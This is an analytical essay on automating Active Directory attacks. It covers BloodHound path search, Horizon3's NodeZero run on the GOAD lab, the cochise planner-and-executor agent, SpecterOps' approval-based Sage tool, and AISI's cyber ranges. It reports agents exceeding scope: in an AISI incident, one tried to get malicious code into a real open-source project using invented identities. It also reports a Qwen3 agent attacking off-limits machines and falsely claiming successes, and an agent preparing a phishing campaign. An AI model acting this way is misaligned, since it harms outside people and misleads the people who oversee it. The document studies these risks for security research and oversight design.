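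### A worked example

Suppose an intruder holds the account of Priya, an ordinary employee, in a made-up domain with seven nodes and seven edges.

| From | To | How control passes |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's account | Web server | Priya can write to the server's computer account |
| Priya's account | Printer-support group | Priya can add members |
| Printer-support group | Server-managers group | The first group belongs to the second |
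| Server-managers group | File server | Members administer the server |
| Web server | File server | The web server can act there in any user's name |
| File server | Omar's account | Omar is logged in, so his hash is in memory |
| Omar's account | Domain | Omar can rewrite the domain's permissions |

The search works outwards from Priya. The first step reaches the web server and the printer-support group. The second reaches the server-managers group and, through the web server, the file server. The third reaches Omar's account, and the fourth reaches the domain. The shortest path is Priya, web server, file server, Omar, domain. The algorithm does not use the meaning of any of the rights, and it works the same way on a graph with millions of edges.

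An administrator who sees this path might remove Priya's right to write to the web server's account. That breaks the four-step path, but a five-step path through the two groups remains. Both paths use the edge from the file server to Omar, so if Omar stops logging in to the file server, the intruder has no route left. SpecterOps calls an edge like this a choke point. Removing Omar's right over the domain would also work, but he may need it for his job. Dunagan and colleagues list unnecessary logins by powerful accounts among the problems organisations can fix without stopping anyone's work.

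### The shortest path and the likeliest path

A path with fewer steps can still be a worse bet. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing a path is the product of the chances of its steps:

- three steps at 50% each: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%
- five steps at 90% each: 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

The longer path is almost five times as likely to work. In the example above, the route through the web server relies on resource-based delegation, which may fail if the organisation has stopped ordinary users from adding computers to the domain. The longer route starts with a simple change to a group.

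Swiler and Phillips pointed out that the same algorithms can find the path most likely to succeed if somebody supplies the probabilities. Each edge is given a length of −ln(p), where p is its chance of success, so that adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The three-step path then has a length of about 2.08 and the five-step path about 0.53, so a shortest-path search picks the five-step path.

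The probabilities are hard to get. According to SpecterOps, the few properties that every BloodHound edge has are its source, its target and when BloodHound last detected it. It is also doubtful that the steps are independent, since a defender who notices the second may block all the later ones.

SpecterOps (2026) accepts the point about its own product. It writes that an attacker takes the path that works, which depends on factors such as which credentials are within reach and which systems are monitored. It adds that a large organisation may have billions of attack paths, so the hard problem is deciding which ones matter. A new feature lets customers connect their own AI agents to BloodHound's findings to help them decide, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026). SpecterOps sells these features, so it has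 an interest in calling the problem unsolved, but the arithmetic above supports its claim.

### NodeZero's 14 minutes

Scripts that automated attacks appeared within months of BloodHound. *The Industrial Revolution Of Lateral Movement* (Beery, 2017) lists GoFetch and DeathStar. GoFetch, first shown in November 2016, was built to follow a path that BloodHound had found. DeathStar was released in 2017.

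The best evidence for the sceptics is a more recent result from NodeZero, a program sold by the security company Horizon3 that tests a customer's network by attacking it. The company announced in *Horizon3’s NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory* (August 2025) that NodeZero had taken over the whole GOAD network in 14 minutes. It estimates that a human expert needs 12 to 16 hours.

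Sunkavally (2025), in *NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, describes the run in detail. Horizon3 had made the lab somewhat harder than the standard version. It had installed every available patch, so the old software bugs were gone, and Microsoft's Defender was running on every machine. NodeZero received a range of addresses and no account. The run went as follows:

1. NodeZero first tried some well-known quick attacks, which failed. It then found a domain controller that let anyone list its users without logging in. One user's description contained a password.
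2. With that account it found a script containing a second password, in a folder on a domain controller. The second account administered a server, which NodeZero controlled after 5 minutes 37 seconds.
3. The server's memory held the hash of an account with administrative rights on a domain controller. NodeZero controlled the first domain at 8:17 and used a forged ticket to take the parent domain at 9:21.
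4. Meanwhile, it used the first account to look into the other forest. There it found an account open to AS-REP roasting, and Horizon3's hardware guessed the password in a couple of minutes. A flawed certificate template (ESC3) then gave it the third domain at 13:45.
5. It confirmed control of the last server at 14:25.

NodeZero was still loading BloodHound's data when it found the certificate flaw, so it gained the third domain through a direct check, not a path query. Most of the fixes are those already described for hashes, certificates and roasting. The two passwords need a simpler fix, which is to search descriptions and scripts for passwords, remove any found there and change them.

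Horizon3 does not say how much of this run, if any, depended on a language model. *NodeZero Solves GOAD*, a page on its website, credits "graph-driven orchestration, LLM reasoning, and battle-tested toolchains". *AI in Horizon3*, the company's general description of its product, says that graph reasoning plans the attack, fixed logic carries it out, and the product "never uses GenAI to create or execute exploits". Language models have supporting roles, such as identifying important accounts, reading files, writing summaries and suggesting a next step when NodeZero stalls.

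Sunkavally's account of the run doesn't mention a language model. In a later article, *Introducing NodeZero® Advanced Data Pilfering*, Sunkavally (2025) writes that regular expressions (fixed text patterns) were enough to extract both passwords. Scripts therefore probably carried out most or all of the run, although a model could have suggested a step. The announcement also suggests this, because it contrasts NodeZero with language models that could not reliably carry out attacks across several machines in research at Carnegie Mellon University.

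The 14-minute figure comes from a company's report on its own product, in a public lab whose flaws and solutions its engineers could study in advance, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar networks. It is still a useful baseline for other results on GOAD. An agent that takes over the lab in a few hours shows that a language model can do the task, but scripts probably did it faster.

### What the graph leaves out

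People who think language models add something reply that the graph only shows an attack path, which an intruder still has to carry out. They say the graph also does not show whether an intruder can guess a password, include credentials left in files, or help when a tool fails. Scripts already fill some of these gaps.

BloodHound can list the accounts open to Kerberoasting, but nothing in the directory shows how strong their passwords are. The only way to find out is to guess. This gap in the graph is a poor argument for language models, because ordinary cracking programs already guess very well. In Horizon3's run, a cracking program needed only a couple of minutes. A model might suggest guesses that suit the organisation, such as a product name or a local football club, but cracking programs can already build variations on a list of such words, and no suggestion helps against a password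 of 120 random characters.

MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* describes how intruders search computers and shared folders for passwords saved in documents, configuration files and source code. An intruder who finds a password gets the rights of its account. Sunkavally warns that security software rarely raises an alarm when someone reads files, so defenders have a better chance of noticing the login that follows.

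Scripts can do much of this searching. *The Value of Data Pilfering at Scale* (Hughes, 2024) reports that NodeZero found a database password in an application's configuration file almost a year before Horizon3 announced its language-model feature. A configuration file has a predictable format, so a fixed pattern can pick out the password.

Horizon3 altered GOAD to show where patterns fail. In the standard lab, the first user's description has the word "Password" next to the password. Horizon3 deleted that word, so only the password remained. It also put another user's password inside a Spanish sentence, replaced a simple script containing a password with a more complicated one, and left a text file with a third user's password on somebody's desktop. Sunkavally writes that a general pattern would have almost no chance of finding the first two. NodeZero, using a language model to read the text,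 found all four passwords and logged in with them.

This is the clearest case of a model adding something, but Horizon3 chose the examples to advertise the feature. It gives no figures for how many passwords the model misses or how many harmless strings it mistakes for passwords. False alarms matter less because NodeZero tests each candidate by logging in, but failed logins leave a record, and too many can lock an account. Sunkavally describes the model extracting a domain administrator's password from a file on a customer's network, which suggests the problem occurs outside the lab.

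The model read text for NodeZero but did not act as an agent. According to Horizon3's documentation, *Advanced Data Pilfering (ADP)*, NodeZero filters files and sends short extracts to Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from 2025. The documentation describes the model's output as advisory, which means that NodeZero's ordinary code decides what to do with any password the model finds. A sceptic can accept this result and still argue that the attack needs a better text reader rather than a language model directing it.

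Scripts can recover from failures that their authors expected. NodeZero's first attacks failed and some later ones produced nothing useful, but it continued with others. Because it tries many things in parallel, one dead end barely slows it.

Unexpected failures are harder for scripted tools to handle. A tool may return an error message that nobody wrote a rule for, or a server may behave oddly because of an old local setting. A person would read the message and try to work out the cause, and a language model might too. Horizon3 seems to agree, since its product consults a model when it stalls. The company has not published how often the model's suggestions work, so the idea is reasonable but has little evidence behind it so far.

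BloodHound maps attack paths but does not carry out the attacks. GoFetch and DeathStar were automating attacks by 2017, and NodeZero does so in customers' networks. An agent that only runs the right tool for each edge of a known path adds almost nothing to what these tools do.

The fifth gap, which may be the most important, is that BloodHound can only find paths made of relationships its developers have built into it. The certificate flaws existed in companies' networks for years before researchers described them and the developers added them to the graph. Until then, BloodHound could report no path to control of a domain that an intruder could have taken over in a few steps.

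The graph can also be wrong about the relationships it does cover. A session may have ended since the data was collected. The creators at first left out entries that deny a right because they rarely saw them at clients, so the program could show a path that such an entry blocked. Robbins also remembers a client whose most sensitive servers were on a separate part of the network that the testers' machine couldn't reach directly. The testers got to them through a domain controller, which every machine in a domain has to communicate with.

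Robbins and Vazarkar ran into these limits on their last test together. The client had been using BloodHound for several years and had closed every path from ordinary users to domain administrators. When the program found nothing, they first suspected a bug, then had to ask colleagues what to do because it had been so long since BloodHound had failed to give them the answer. Robbins later saw the episode as a success for the product, but it also shows that testers have to work out an attack themselves when BloodHound finds no path.

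### What remains for a model to contribute

The sceptics are right about much of the work. Graph search and scripts are quick and sufficient in a domain with a known kind of path and predictable passwords. In *Thinking in Graphs*, dos Santos (2026) unintentionally strengthens their case by arguing that a model can chain attacks together if it has a graph database as its memory, because finding the chain then becomes a database query. If so, much of the ability to chain attacks comes from the database. But he leaves open how reliably a model can fill the graph from raw tool output, and queries will miss any edge that hasn't been recorded.

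That leaves fewer jobs for a language model: understanding text that no pattern covers, working out why a tool failed, choosing between paths using facts outside the graph, and finding a path when the graph shows none.

A fair test would give a scripted tool and an agent the same foothold in the same domain, changed in ways that the script's developers could not have anticipated and the model's training data could not have covered. If the agent gains control of the domain and the script stops, the sceptics are wrong about that domain. If both succeed, the agent has added little except perhaps convenience, though that matters if it lets people attack who could neither write such a script nor buy one. Testing the same script with a language model that only reads files would help explain any advantage the agent has. If this combination does as well as the agent, the model was useful for reading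 files and did not need to direct the attack.

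## The view that agents still need a person to direct them

People who hold this view argue that an agent can carry out single steps of an attack but loses track during a long one, so a person has to choose each next step. They also argue that even an agent that could finish an attack alone should not act in a real network without a person's approval. Newer models have invalidated much of the evidence for the first claim and made the second more urgent.

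### When people ran the commands

Early systems such as PentestGPT relied on a person to enter the commands. According to netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), PentestGPT scored 228% better than GPT-3.5 alone and came 24th out of 248 teams in a hacking competition.

A person and a model produced those results together. The operator could fix a wrong parameter before running a command. Such corrections can matter, since when a later system ran its model's commands unedited, more than a third were invalid.

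That later system was cochise, which Happe and Cito built to plan and carry out an attack with no operator. They contrast it with two other projects that automated only part of an attack. MITRE's Caldera, which imitates known attackers, follows a plan that people choose. ChainReactor, a research system, uses a planning algorithm to work out chains of flaws, but people have to exploit them by hand. Happe and Cito describe cochise as the first fully autonomous language-model system to compromise accounts in a realistic Active Directory lab, GOAD.

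### Planner and executor

Cochise splits the attack between a planner and an executor. In the best of the early versions, the planner used o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and the executor used the cheaper GPT-4o. A run repeats four steps:

1. The planner updates a tree of tasks, an idea that comes from PentestGPT. The tree is a nested to-do list in plain text, with findings noted under the tasks that produced them.
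2. The planner picks one task and writes a short briefing for it, which should include any usernames or passwords the task needs.
3. A new executor receives the task and the briefing. It issues commands on the attacker's Linux machine, reads the output and tries again if something fails. It gets at most ten rounds, and the harness stops any command that runs for more than ten minutes.
4. The executor writes a summary. The planner receives this along with the commands and their output, and the harness deletes the executor's memory.

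The tree is therefore the only long-term memory in this version. This lets a user resume an old run by loading a saved tree, and an executor's muddled context is discarded when its task ends. The drawback is that each new executor lacks any information the planner fails to pass on.

Happe and Cito also tried using GPT-4o to update the tree. In their initial tests, the agent could then no longer complete multi-step attacks, even though the executor had not changed. This supports the ability claim because it suggests that the hard part was deciding what to do next, which a human director would do.

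### Eleven accounts in six runs

The published article compares five set-ups, each tested in six runs of up to two hours. Happe and Cito kept adding runs to a set-up until two in a row produced no new account and no new lead. The set-up that took longest to reach that point needed six runs, so they gave every set-up six. They counted an account only if the agent obtained its password in plain text or successfully used its hash or ticket.

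The pairing of o1 and GPT-4o compromised an average of 1.83 accounts per run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also reasons before answering, averaged 0.83. GPT-4o alone and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason this way, averaged 0.33. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 could not use its results to update the plan and regularly reported successes that had not happened. The lab has 33 accounts, according to a summary of the work by Happe and Cito, so the best average was about one account in 18. The instructions named domain control as the final goal, and Happe and Cito report no run that reached it.

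The six runs with o1 and GPT-4o went as follows.

| Length | Tasks issued | Accounts | Leads left over | Invalid commands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 min | 36 | 3 | 6 | 38.3% | $18.30 |
| 120 min | 25 | 2 | 5 | 45.7% | $9.30 |
| 114 min | 48 | 3 | 8 | 37.8% | $26.07 |
| 113 min | 61 | 1 | 8 | 31.9% | $35.68 |
| 122 min | 38 | 1 | 6 | 27.5% | $16.90 |
| 104 min | 66 | 1 | 6 | 34.7% | $33.39 |

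A lead is a concrete opening that the planner recorded in its tree but had not exploited by the end, such as an uncracked hash or a certificate server with a suspicious setting.

The agent gained one account in each of the two runs where it issued the most tasks, and two in the run where it issued the fewest. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not support the idea that the agent only needed to work faster. Invalid commands do not explain the differences either, since the agent did better in the run with the highest share of them than in the run with the lowest.

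Planning took most of the time and accounted for 94% of the cost. The planner took about 56 seconds to update the tree and 33 to choose a task, which adds up to more than an hour over an average run.

Happe and Cito put the average cost of an account at about $17.50. That is the mean of six separate ratios, which gives a lot of weight to the expensive runs that gained a single account. Dividing the total cost by the 11 accounts gives $12.70. They also compare the agent's cost of around $12 an hour with the $100 to $300 that testing companies charge. The agent is cheaper per hour, but it gained about one account in that time, whereas a client pays a testing company for a much fuller examination of the network.

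### Why the runs stalled

The agent sometimes stalled because it pursued a dead end for too long. Happe and Cito call this a rabbit hole, and count one when the planner issues the same task more than about five times in a row. All six runs had at least one. In some cases the agent tried to decrypt a password that a Windows script had stored encrypted, and wrote one program after another to imitate the Windows function on Linux. In others it kept trying to guess a service account's strong password from its ticket, or to break into the database server.

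The strong password is the clearest example, because an experienced tester would have moved on once the likely guesses failed. But human testers also spend too long on unproductive leads, as they told Happe and Cito in an earlier interview study.

Other stalls occurred because the planner did not pass on information. In a typical case, an executor captured a hash and reported it, and the planner recorded it in the tree. The planner then assigned a new executor to crack the hash but left the hash out of the briefing, or sometimes wrote a placeholder instead. The new executor had to search the disk for a saved copy or capture the hash again. If neither worked, the task failed even though an earlier executor had already captured the hash.

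Tool errors were the most frequent problem. On average, 35.9% of commands were invalid, and one password-cracking program rejected 94% of the agent's attempts because the hashes were in the wrong format. Many errors were harmless because the program returned an error message at once and the executor corrected the command. The executor also installed missing programs without being asked. Errors did more harm when a program accepted a meaningless value and then reported a network failure, which led the agent to look for the problem in the wrong place. Some programs waited for a person to type something, and the agent lost ten minutes each time. An executor could not pass on what it had learned about a tool, so the next one often made the same mistake.

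The last cause was that the agent dropped leads it had noticed. An average of 6.5 leads remained at the end of a run, and the two-hour limit explains only some of these. The planner included several advanced attacks in its trees, such as abusing unconstrained delegation and logging in with a stolen hash, but never selected any of them.

The agents also overlooked obvious details. The testers who read the logs kept a list of "almost there" attacks, which would have worked with a trivial change. In one, an agent listed accounts whose descriptions contained passwords but did not notice the passwords. In another, an agent sent the right request about the right domain to the wrong domain controller. NodeZero's scripts found a password in a description within minutes, so the 2025 agents were worse than ordinary software at spotting such passwords.

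A person watching the tree could have prevented many of these stalls with a sentence or two. Happe and Cito suggest that feedback from an experienced tester may be the most robust way to get agents out of rabbit holes, but they did not test this. Their results show that the agents stalled when working alone, and it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that a person would have got them moving. Changes to the harness could also help, and dos Santos designed NeuroSploit partly to avoid the failures of cochise.

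### The hash that would not load

In one logged run, the agent also recovered well from a failure. It found an account vulnerable to AS-REP roasting and captured the account's login reply, but neither of its password-cracking programs could load the reply. The planner recorded the failure in its tree and added four tasks beneath it: check which format the programs accept, obtain the reply again in that format if necessary, retry the cracking, and test any password this produced. The second copy loaded, and the agent cracked the password and confirmed that it worked.

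The agent correctly guessed the cause of this failure from two unhelpful error messages, although nobody had written a rule for it. That kind of diagnosis is hard to script. But the agent had also created the problem. The developers of a scripted tool make sure in advance that its parts accept each other's formats, and NodeZero carried out the same kind of attack in a couple of minutes with no such trouble. The recovery is evidence that a 2024 model could diagnose a fault, but weaker evidence that this ability made it a better attacker than a script.

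### Cochise with 2026 models

All five of these models are long out of date. Happe has since run cochise with newer ones, and the *Cochise* README lists informal results from the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 took over all three GOAD domains within 90 minutes. GPT-5.4 took over one or two before cochise itself crashed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open-weight model he tried, sometimes took over one.

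In *Cochise*, a later and more careful test, Happe and Cito (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 five times each with no person directing them.

| | o1 with GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that took at least one domain | none reported | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Runs that took all three | none reported | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accounts per hour | about 1 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
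| Cost per hour | about $12 | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Cost per account | $12.70 | $0.11 | $0.74 |

The rows about domains are more informative than the ones about accounts. An agent that controls a domain can copy the password hashes of every account in it at once, so the number of compromised accounts jumps as soon as the agent takes control. A forty-fold rise in accounts compromised per hour therefore doesn't mean that the agent is forty times as capable.

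Cochise had also changed. The newer version has a separate store for accounts and findings, which the planner and the executors can both add to. The store keeps some of the information that the first version lost, so the models don't account for all of the improvement. Still, the harness remains small, at 630 lines of code, and the improvement is very large. On GOAD, an agent no longer needs a person to get it from a foothold to domain control.

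The remaining part of the ability claim is mostly about reliability. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In his netidee post, Happe calls consistency one of the most important open challenges, because a professional tester can't do much with a system that works brilliantly once and fails the next time.

Inconsistent results may matter less to an intruder, who can run the agent more than once. If each run has a 60% chance of taking all three domains and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In a real network the runs would not be independent, since a failed run can lock accounts or alert the defenders. Tests on GOAD can't show how much that matters. Happe and Cito conclude that GOAD now leaves little room to measure further progress.

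### Whether the models remembered the answers

Happe and Cito checked the early logs and found no sign that the agent was reciting GOAD's published answers. This makes recitation unlikely but does not rule out subtler kinds of memory. Guessed passwords are especially hard to judge. The o1 agent noticed that the usernames came from *Game of Thrones* and proposed passwords on that theme. It could have taken them from the television series or from a web page about GOAD, and the logs would look the same either way.

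I think memory is unlikely to explain much of what the 2025 agents achieved, and the agent's failures are better evidence for this than its clean record. One file in the lab is a message from Jon to Arya that mentions "Needle", a hint at a password. The agent read the message and picked out both names, but it did not connect them with domain accounts and never added "Needle" to its password guesses. A model that had learned the walkthrough well would probably have used the hint.

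The 2026 models may have learned from cochise's own runs as well as from the walkthrough, because Happe and Cito put the logs of their first experiments online in 2025. Those logs record successful attacks on GOAD step by step. A cleaner test would rename the accounts, change the passwords and move the flaws to other machines. Horizon3 made a few changes of this kind to the lab, but it did so to test how well a model reads files.

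### Why an able agent might still need approval

One argument for human direction concerns authority, and it applies even if agents never get stuck. A hired tester works within a scope the client has agreed to, tries not to break anything and has to answer for mistakes. Even a very capable agent can fail to do any of these things.

Of the reasons for having a person direct the agent, scope is the easiest to see in the cochise runs. Qwen3 attacked some of the machines that its instructions had placed off limits, and it also abandoned the test's goal for unrelated tasks. In one of the "almost there" attacks, an agent prepared a phishing campaign against the lab's users. The campaign failed because GOAD has no outgoing mail server and no real employees. The instructions hadn't prohibited phishing, and in a company with a working mail server, staff could have received the messages before anyone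 noticed the omission.

Even when every step is within scope, an agent can do serious damage by locking accounts with wrong password guesses or crashing the servers it attacks. Happe and Cito advise other researchers to rebuild GOAD after each run because of the agent's destructive actions. Rebuilding takes two to three hours in a lab and isn't an option in a client's live domain. The abstract of their published article cites "critical safety concerns that necessitate human oversight", and Happe writes in the README that nobody should use cochise against a real system.

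Accountability is harder to test. If an agent resets the password of a hospital's duty manager at night, the hospital will want to know who made that decision. The model can't sign a contract or pay for the harm. Under the README, the user is responsible and must own the target or have written permission to test it. A user who did not see the step before the agent took it can't easily accept that responsibility.

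### Sage and the cost of approving each step

SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, has built a tool around human approval. Van Tuyl (2026) introduced the tool, *Sage*, on 10 November as an open-source assistant for assumed-breach tests. It plans tasks, uses BloodHound and waits for the operator's approval. Sage is part of Mythic, a SpecterOps program that testers use to control the machines they have taken over. According to SpecterOps's documentation, Sage runs on the Mythic server, not on those machines, and connects to models from several providers.

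*Sage* did not always have this safeguard. An undated README, apparently from an earlier version, warned against using the tool in production because it had no controls and no human in the loop for the commands it issued.

The operator's job has changed since PentestGPT, where a person ran the commands because the software couldn't. Sage's operator decides whether the software may go ahead. This division of work is sensible for a paid test, but it is a design choice by a company that also sells testing by human experts. It does not show that the model would fail without an operator.

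Requiring approval also has drawbacks. An average run of cochise with o1 issued about 210 commands in just under two hours, or one every 33 seconds. Nobody can examine commands properly at that rate for long, and newer models may work faster. Approving whole tasks is more manageable, at one every two and a half minutes, but a task's description may not show how the agent will complete it. An operator could approve "gain access to the file server" without realising that the agent will lock somebody out in the process.

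One compromise is to let the agent read freely and stop it only before it changes something. In Active Directory, the agent could list a group's members or read an access-control list, but it would be stopped before adding a member or rewriting the list. An agent can still do harm by copying secrets without changing anything. Happe and Cito argue in *Cochise* that the harness is the natural place for such checks because every command passes through it. The harness can block a command, or ask a person or a second model to review it first.

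### The out-of-scope actions in AISI's tests

An incident in July 2026 made the concern about scope much less hypothetical. To compare two cyber ranges, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attempt them in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes ten of those runs, in which the agents took 19 actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations.

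In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but writes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The one-in-five figure is only a rough estimate of how often Mythos 5 oversteps, because one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

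AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. But some agents behaved the same way with a correct prompt. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. It stresses that the public cannot use the models in the configurations it tested.

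The incident supports the argument for authority more than the argument for having a person at every step. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour. An operator who had to approve each task would probably have caught the plan earlier, but so would a firewall. AISI's main remedies are monitoring that can block an action as it happens and tighter limits on internet access.

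Technical limits of this kind work well at the edge of a network, where the harness can block any outside connection, but they are less useful inside a client's domain. Resetting a test account's password involves the same kind of request to the same domain controller as resetting the finance director's, and both requests may be within the agreed range of addresses. Somebody who knows the organisation has to decide which accounts the agent may touch, either in advance or at the time.

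All of this applies to people who have permission to be in the network. A criminal has no client and may not care if an agent locks accounts or contacts strangers. The need for approval is a good reason to supervise agents working for a client, but it does not protect defenders from an intruder who lets an agent run unsupervised.

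## The view that frontier models can take a domain on their own

The best evidence that the newest models need no direction comes from two of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for attack and defence exercises. In April 2026 a model finished the easier range, The Last Ones, for the first time. By December two other models had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed.

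### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) planted a route to full control. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, so the exercise is much like an assumed-breach test.

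Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens.

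A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from end to end. AISI took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time. The results are therefore poor evidence that the later version was better, but good evidence that an agent could sometimes complete a long attack. The agents of 2025 had stalled on GOAD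 before finishing.

In April, Mythos Preview also failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, even though it could finish a different weak network. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks on its own once it had access. The ranges had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

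### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

Even a 30% success rate on a long attack requires an agent to be very reliable at each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same independent chance *p* of success, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then p³². Setting this equal to 0.3 gives p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963, so the agent needs a better than 96% chance of success at each step.

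| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Small gains in reliability therefore make a large difference to long attacks. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% success per step goes from finishing about one attempt in five to almost three in four. This helps explain how one model can fail a range every time and a somewhat better one can pass it nearly every time, without a sudden improvement at individual steps.

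But the calculation overstates how reliable each try has to be, because a failed try doesn't usually end the attack. An agent can correct a command, use another tool or look for a different route. If it gets three independent tries at each step, a two-in-three chance of success on each try is enough, because the probability of failing all three is (1/3)³, or about 3.7%.

| Tries allowed at each step | Success needed per try to finish 30% of attempts |
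|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 28% |

An agent that fails at most of what it tries can therefore still take over a network if it notices each failure and has the budget to continue. That fits the importance of the token limit on The Last Ones. Such an attack can also be very noisy. With up to ten tries per step and a 28% chance of success each time, a completed attack would include about 70 failed tries. In The Last Ones these failures only use up tokens, but in a company some of them would lock accounts or leave unusual log entries.

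Retries aren't independent either. An agent that has misunderstood a step may fail at it ten times for the same reason, as the earlier agents did when they kept guessing a strong password. The averages for The Last Ones suggest that something like this happened. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across ten attempts, including 96 in the three complete attempts. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps before stalling. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended an attempt, the failed attempts would have averaged only about 12.

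Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. Under the simple model, an agent that averages 16 steps should finish roughly one attempt in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Neither comparison is conclusive with so few attempts, but together they suggest that a few hard steps late in the attack stopped the models and that most other steps were easy for them. If so, few steps have a success rate near the 96% average, and a model that learned to get past two or three obstacles could go from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

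### How AISI built Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) needed a harder range once models could finish The Last Ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) emphasises that nobody planted a route to compromise, so an agent had to find one that the builders did not know about.

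*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's three separate Active Directory forests, which serve corporate use, management, and research and development. Controlling one forest does not automatically give an intruder control of the others, whereas in The Last Ones an intruder was guaranteed a path through the network.

The protections include several that address the misconfigurations common in ordinary domains:

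- Administrators use a dedicated workstation for privileged work. Their credentials should therefore not be left in the memory of an employee's laptop or an ordinary server.
- Computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it much harder for an intruder to relay somebody else's login, as in the certificate flaw ESC8.
- Single sign-on lets employees use one login for several services, so there are fewer separate passwords to reuse or write down.
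- Endpoint protection on the machines looks for malicious programs and behaviour.

Each agent started on a Linux machine of the kind testers use, with network access but no domain credentials. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. Anyone with this hash controls that domain. The agents received only this objective, whereas those in the 2025 tests on GOAD also had a list of possible usernames.

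AISI kept internet access off throughout, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The agents therefore could not look up documentation, download new tools, or repeat the out-of-scope attacks on real people that AISI had seen in July.

### Results on Zero Energy

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
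|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successful run | no successful run |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it lacks the ability. Other tests found a smaller gap between these generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model completed 59% of full attack scenarios on average, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy is scored pass or fail on a single goal, so a moderate difference in skill can produce a much larger difference in results.

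Press coverage focused on the fastest run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that this run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The result is real but unrepresentative, since the median run took almost three times as long. Some articles also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares building a test with passing it, so it does not show how long human attackers would need.

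Median cost divided by median time is about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model is cheaper per success mainly because it finishes sooner. Its median cost of $168 would buy between half an hour and two hours from a professional testing company at the rates Happe and Cito used. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for an attempt at The Last Ones, so a bigger budget can't be the main explanation for the improvement since April.

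At these prices an attacker does not have to rely on a single run. AISI carried out the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so it must have run several at once. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could do the same against one organisation or a dozen.

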